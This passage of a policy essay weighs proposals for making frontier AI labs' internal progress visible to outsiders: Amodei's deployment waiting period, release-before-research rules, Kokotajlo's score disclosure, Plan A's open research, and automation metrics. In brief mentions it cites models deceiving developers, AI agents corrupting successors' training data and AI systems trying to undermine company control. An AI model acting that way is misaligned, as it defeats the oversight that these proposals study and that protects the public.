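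The rules above would probably not have helped Australia. California's 15-day deadline mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But those reports go to California and EU officials, who have no duty to pass them on to the Australian government.

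A sudden acceleration in research would be harder to report than a break-in, which happens on a particular day and has a victim who may find traces of it. Research speeds up over months, people disagree about how to measure the acceleration, and nobody outside the company has records to check.

### Making each new model wait

Amodei has proposed requiring companies to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for all companies.

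A waiting period gives evaluators time to study a model before it speeds up research, but the company could keep the model secret from outsiders during that time and afterwards. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse, so for now its new models could finish their 14-day wait and start work on their successors without the public having used them.

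The waiting period is one of five principles in Amodei's proposal, and some of the others would reveal more. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would check whether the company was following its own rules. The government could block internal use as well as releases. Evaluators, and probably officials, would therefore learn that a model existed and roughly what it could do.

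A more detailed design would create a dated record of every important model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers file a hash with an auditor before a waiting period of 10 to 90 days begins. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a model's parameters. Changing any parameter changes the fingerprint, but nobody can use the fingerprint to reconstruct the model. An auditor could therefore check later that a company is using the model it registered, without holding a copy that someone might steal.

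annawang would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, not with the one just before it, so that a company couldn't avoid waiting by improving its models in small steps. If the rule applied to gains of at least 5 points on a capability index, for example, the third 2-point step would trigger it.

Other ways of cheating are harder to prevent. A fingerprint can't reveal anything about a model the company never registered, so the auditor would also need to inspect the company's computers. Researchers could informally ask a new model for advice. Anthropic's version also lets staff use the model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. A model checking the training code for security flaws might find a mistake that was slowing training down, and forbidding the company to fix it would be strange.

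Even if every company complied, the wait would slow an explosion only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single waiting period because each generation of models has to wait. But research continues during each wait because the company can use its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

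The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gets similar results. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses use the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland considers the wait promising but would make it longer.

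Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day version much more harshly. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway explosion would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay it by only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

A four-month delay would still help outsiders somewhat. The public got a model of the same class as Mythos after about three and a half months, so the delay might give outsiders one more release to learn from before superintelligence arrived.

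The wait would slow the developer down, which matters if competitors don't have to wait too, but it wouldn't give them any technical information or spread dangerous abilities. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A four-month delay could therefore use up a third to two-thirds of an American lead over China.

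### Release before research

Patel would start the waiting period only when the public gets the model, and would make it last at least 90 days. Brinton would also require companies to release a model before using it for research, but with no wait after release. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and needs 60 days to prepare it for release. The rules would then apply as follows.

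| Rule | When the model could start helping to build its successor | What the public would have by then |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 January | Nothing |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 15 January | Nothing |
| Amodei's proposal, with a 90-day wait | 1 April | The model, if the company chose to release it |
| Brinton's rule | 2 March | The model, from that day |
| Patel's rule | 31 May | The model, for the past 90 days |

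Under these two rules, anyone could test a company's research models and see how capable they were. Successive releases would also show how fast the models were improving. The company couldn't keep several generations of improvements to itself, because it would have to release each model before using it to help build the next. Under Patel's rule, the public would have had each model for at least three months before the company used it for research.

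The rules let companies keep their methods secret, and a company could still speed up its research without using a new model. It could run far more copies of an already public model, give them better tools, or save up improvements in training methods and use them all at once in the next model. It might also release a model in name only, at a price almost nobody would pay.

An exception that Patel himself suggests creates a more serious problem. He would let the public versions refuse to do frontier AI research, so that competitors couldn't use them to start their own explosions. However, the ability to do this research is the one outsiders most need to measure. They could test how well the model wrote software or proved theorems, but would have to guess how good it was at designing training runs. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving a few trusted testers a version without the refusals,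 though the public would then depend on those testers.

Release would also help competitors copy the model by training their own models on its answers during the 90 days when its developer wasn't allowed to use it for research. If the public version refused research questions, competitors would learn less about AI research directly, but they could still copy its general reasoning and coding skills and then train their models to do research. Patel wants the rule to apply to the entire industry, which would protect American companies from one another but not from companies abroad.

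On dangerous capabilities, Patel argues that the problems a company has to solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it has to solve before letting the model build its successor. For example, monitoring that can't catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon won't catch a group of AI agents corrupting the next model's training data.

That argument is strong for models that might act against their developer, but weaker for misuse by people. A company can choose which employees use an internal model and watch them closely, while a public model's safeguards have to hold up against millions of strangers, some of whom will keep trying until they get round them. A model that is good at hacking could therefore be too dangerous to sell but fairly safe in the hands of 50 vetted researchers. Under Patel's rule, if the company never built good enough safeguards for the public, its researchers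 could never use the model.

Brinton doesn't expect the rule to slow AI enough by itself. The rule is appealing because it is clear, would cost companies little revenue, and would still let the US keep its lead over China.

### Publishing internal scores

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo proposes that AI companies disclose what their internal models can do without releasing the models to everyone. He asks chief executives to promise not to carry out an intelligence explosion in secret, and wants commitments or regulations that would make it hard to break that promise unnoticed. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results on all the important measures of capability. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally.

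Publishing the scores regularly would reveal the pace of progress, which none of the current laws does. For example, OpenAI's pretraining losses had been falling unusually fast for about nine months before the company published them. Monthly updates would probably have made the change visible by spring.

The main weakness is that the company would calculate its own scores. It could leave its best model off the list, test it carelessly, or choose benchmarks on which every recent model scores close to 100%. Giving researchers access would partly guard against this, because thousands of people could compare the published scores with their own results, but they couldn't check a model the company hadn't disclosed.

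Researchers could also leak a model's answers to competitors. If 100 of the ten thousand researchers each passed on 1,500 exchanges, a competitor would have 150,000, about as many as Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting from Claude. Kokotajlo wants heavy monitoring, but honest researchers looking for flaws in a model also send it thousands of questions, so a high number of questions wouldn't by itself identify a leaker.

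Kokotajlo accepts that his measures would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this harm. Foreign spies would find out most of it anyway, and an argument for why a model is safe does little to help a competitor build one. The scores reveal little about methods, so publishing them would help bad actors much less than opening the models to ten thousand people. In return, he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into finding mistakes in the companies' safety arguments.

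### Opening all the research

*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the US and China to regulate frontier AI jointly, would require the most disclosure. As Cotra (2026) summarises the central idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see anything an AI researcher could see, such as training code or results, and run any experiment a researcher could run. The models' parameters would stay inaccessible, even to the companies' own researchers, as would customers' data.

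This would expose every part of an intelligence explosion, from the existence of a project to its methods. Outsiders would also no longer have to know what to ask, a problem METR keeps running into. When METR prepared its report on the risks of frontier AI in 2026, it had to justify each question by showing an obvious connection to those risks. It could ask whether a company used a particular kind of model architecture, but it couldn't ask the company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence, and when others saw what the companies had agreed to release, they raised many new points.

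If all the research were open, people could notice things that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at competing companies would be particularly good at this, because they understand the work and have a strong incentive to report a competitor that breaks the rules. Anyone could check whether a company was secretly training its models to be loyal to its leaders.

Such openness would still not reveal a project that a country ran on hidden chips outside the agreement. Thousands of AI agents would also produce far more code and notes than people could read. They would probably notice an acceleration from the results, but they might miss a single dangerous experiment.

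Cotra acknowledges that the plan would essentially wipe out the companies' intellectual property and require the US to give up a large part of its lead over China. Protecting the parameters would stop people from copying a finished model, but anyone with enough chips could use the published methods to train another one. The plan therefore depends on China and the US controlling who has those chips.

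Cotra expects the world will have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. METR is trying to develop one. When it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it published most of its evidence but not its code or its instructions to AI models. Even this limited disclosure helps competitors, and is partly meant to. In her September essay, Cotra explains that AI companies mainly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult.

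### Measuring how much of the research AI does

A government could learn a good deal about an intelligence explosion without seeing any methods, from a few numbers that a company could easily report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They want governments to set up confidential reporting, and suggest starting with four of the metrics:

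- how a company divides its computing power among different uses
- the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff
- how far the company relies on AI for high-stakes decisions
- how often AI systems try to undermine the company's control over them

If a company had to report how it divides its computing power, its next report would show any shift of chips from customers to research agents, which satellites can't detect.

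Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable. The capital share, for example, can rise for different reasons. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on researchers, so its capital share is 80%. If AI replaces half the researchers and the company spends the $1 billion saved on running the AI, the share rises to 90%. But it also rises to 90% if the company keeps all its researchers and spends another $10 billion on a bigger training run. The number of researchers, another proposed metric, would distinguish the two cases because it would halve only in the first.

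Companies already publish some figures of this kind, but they choose which ones. Anthropic, for example, reported an eightfold rise in code output, which sounds dramatic but doesn't show how much faster its models are improving. A standard set of metrics would make it harder for companies to publish only the impressive or only the reassuring numbers. A company could still report false figures, so someone, such as evaluators with the same access as employees, would have to check them against its internal records.

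Disclosing the four metrics would help competitors much less than open research would, and wouldn't spread dangerous capabilities at all. The metrics are still commercially sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them how heavily a company was investing in automated research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that governments might receive only industry-wide totals.

Reporting only industry totals would protect individual companies' information, but it could hide a sharp change at one of them. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 30% of their computing power for AI research agents, and one then raises its share to 80%. The industry's figure would rise from 30% to 40%, which officials could easily mistake for steady growth at every company. They would need separate figures from each company to notice that one was pulling ahead.
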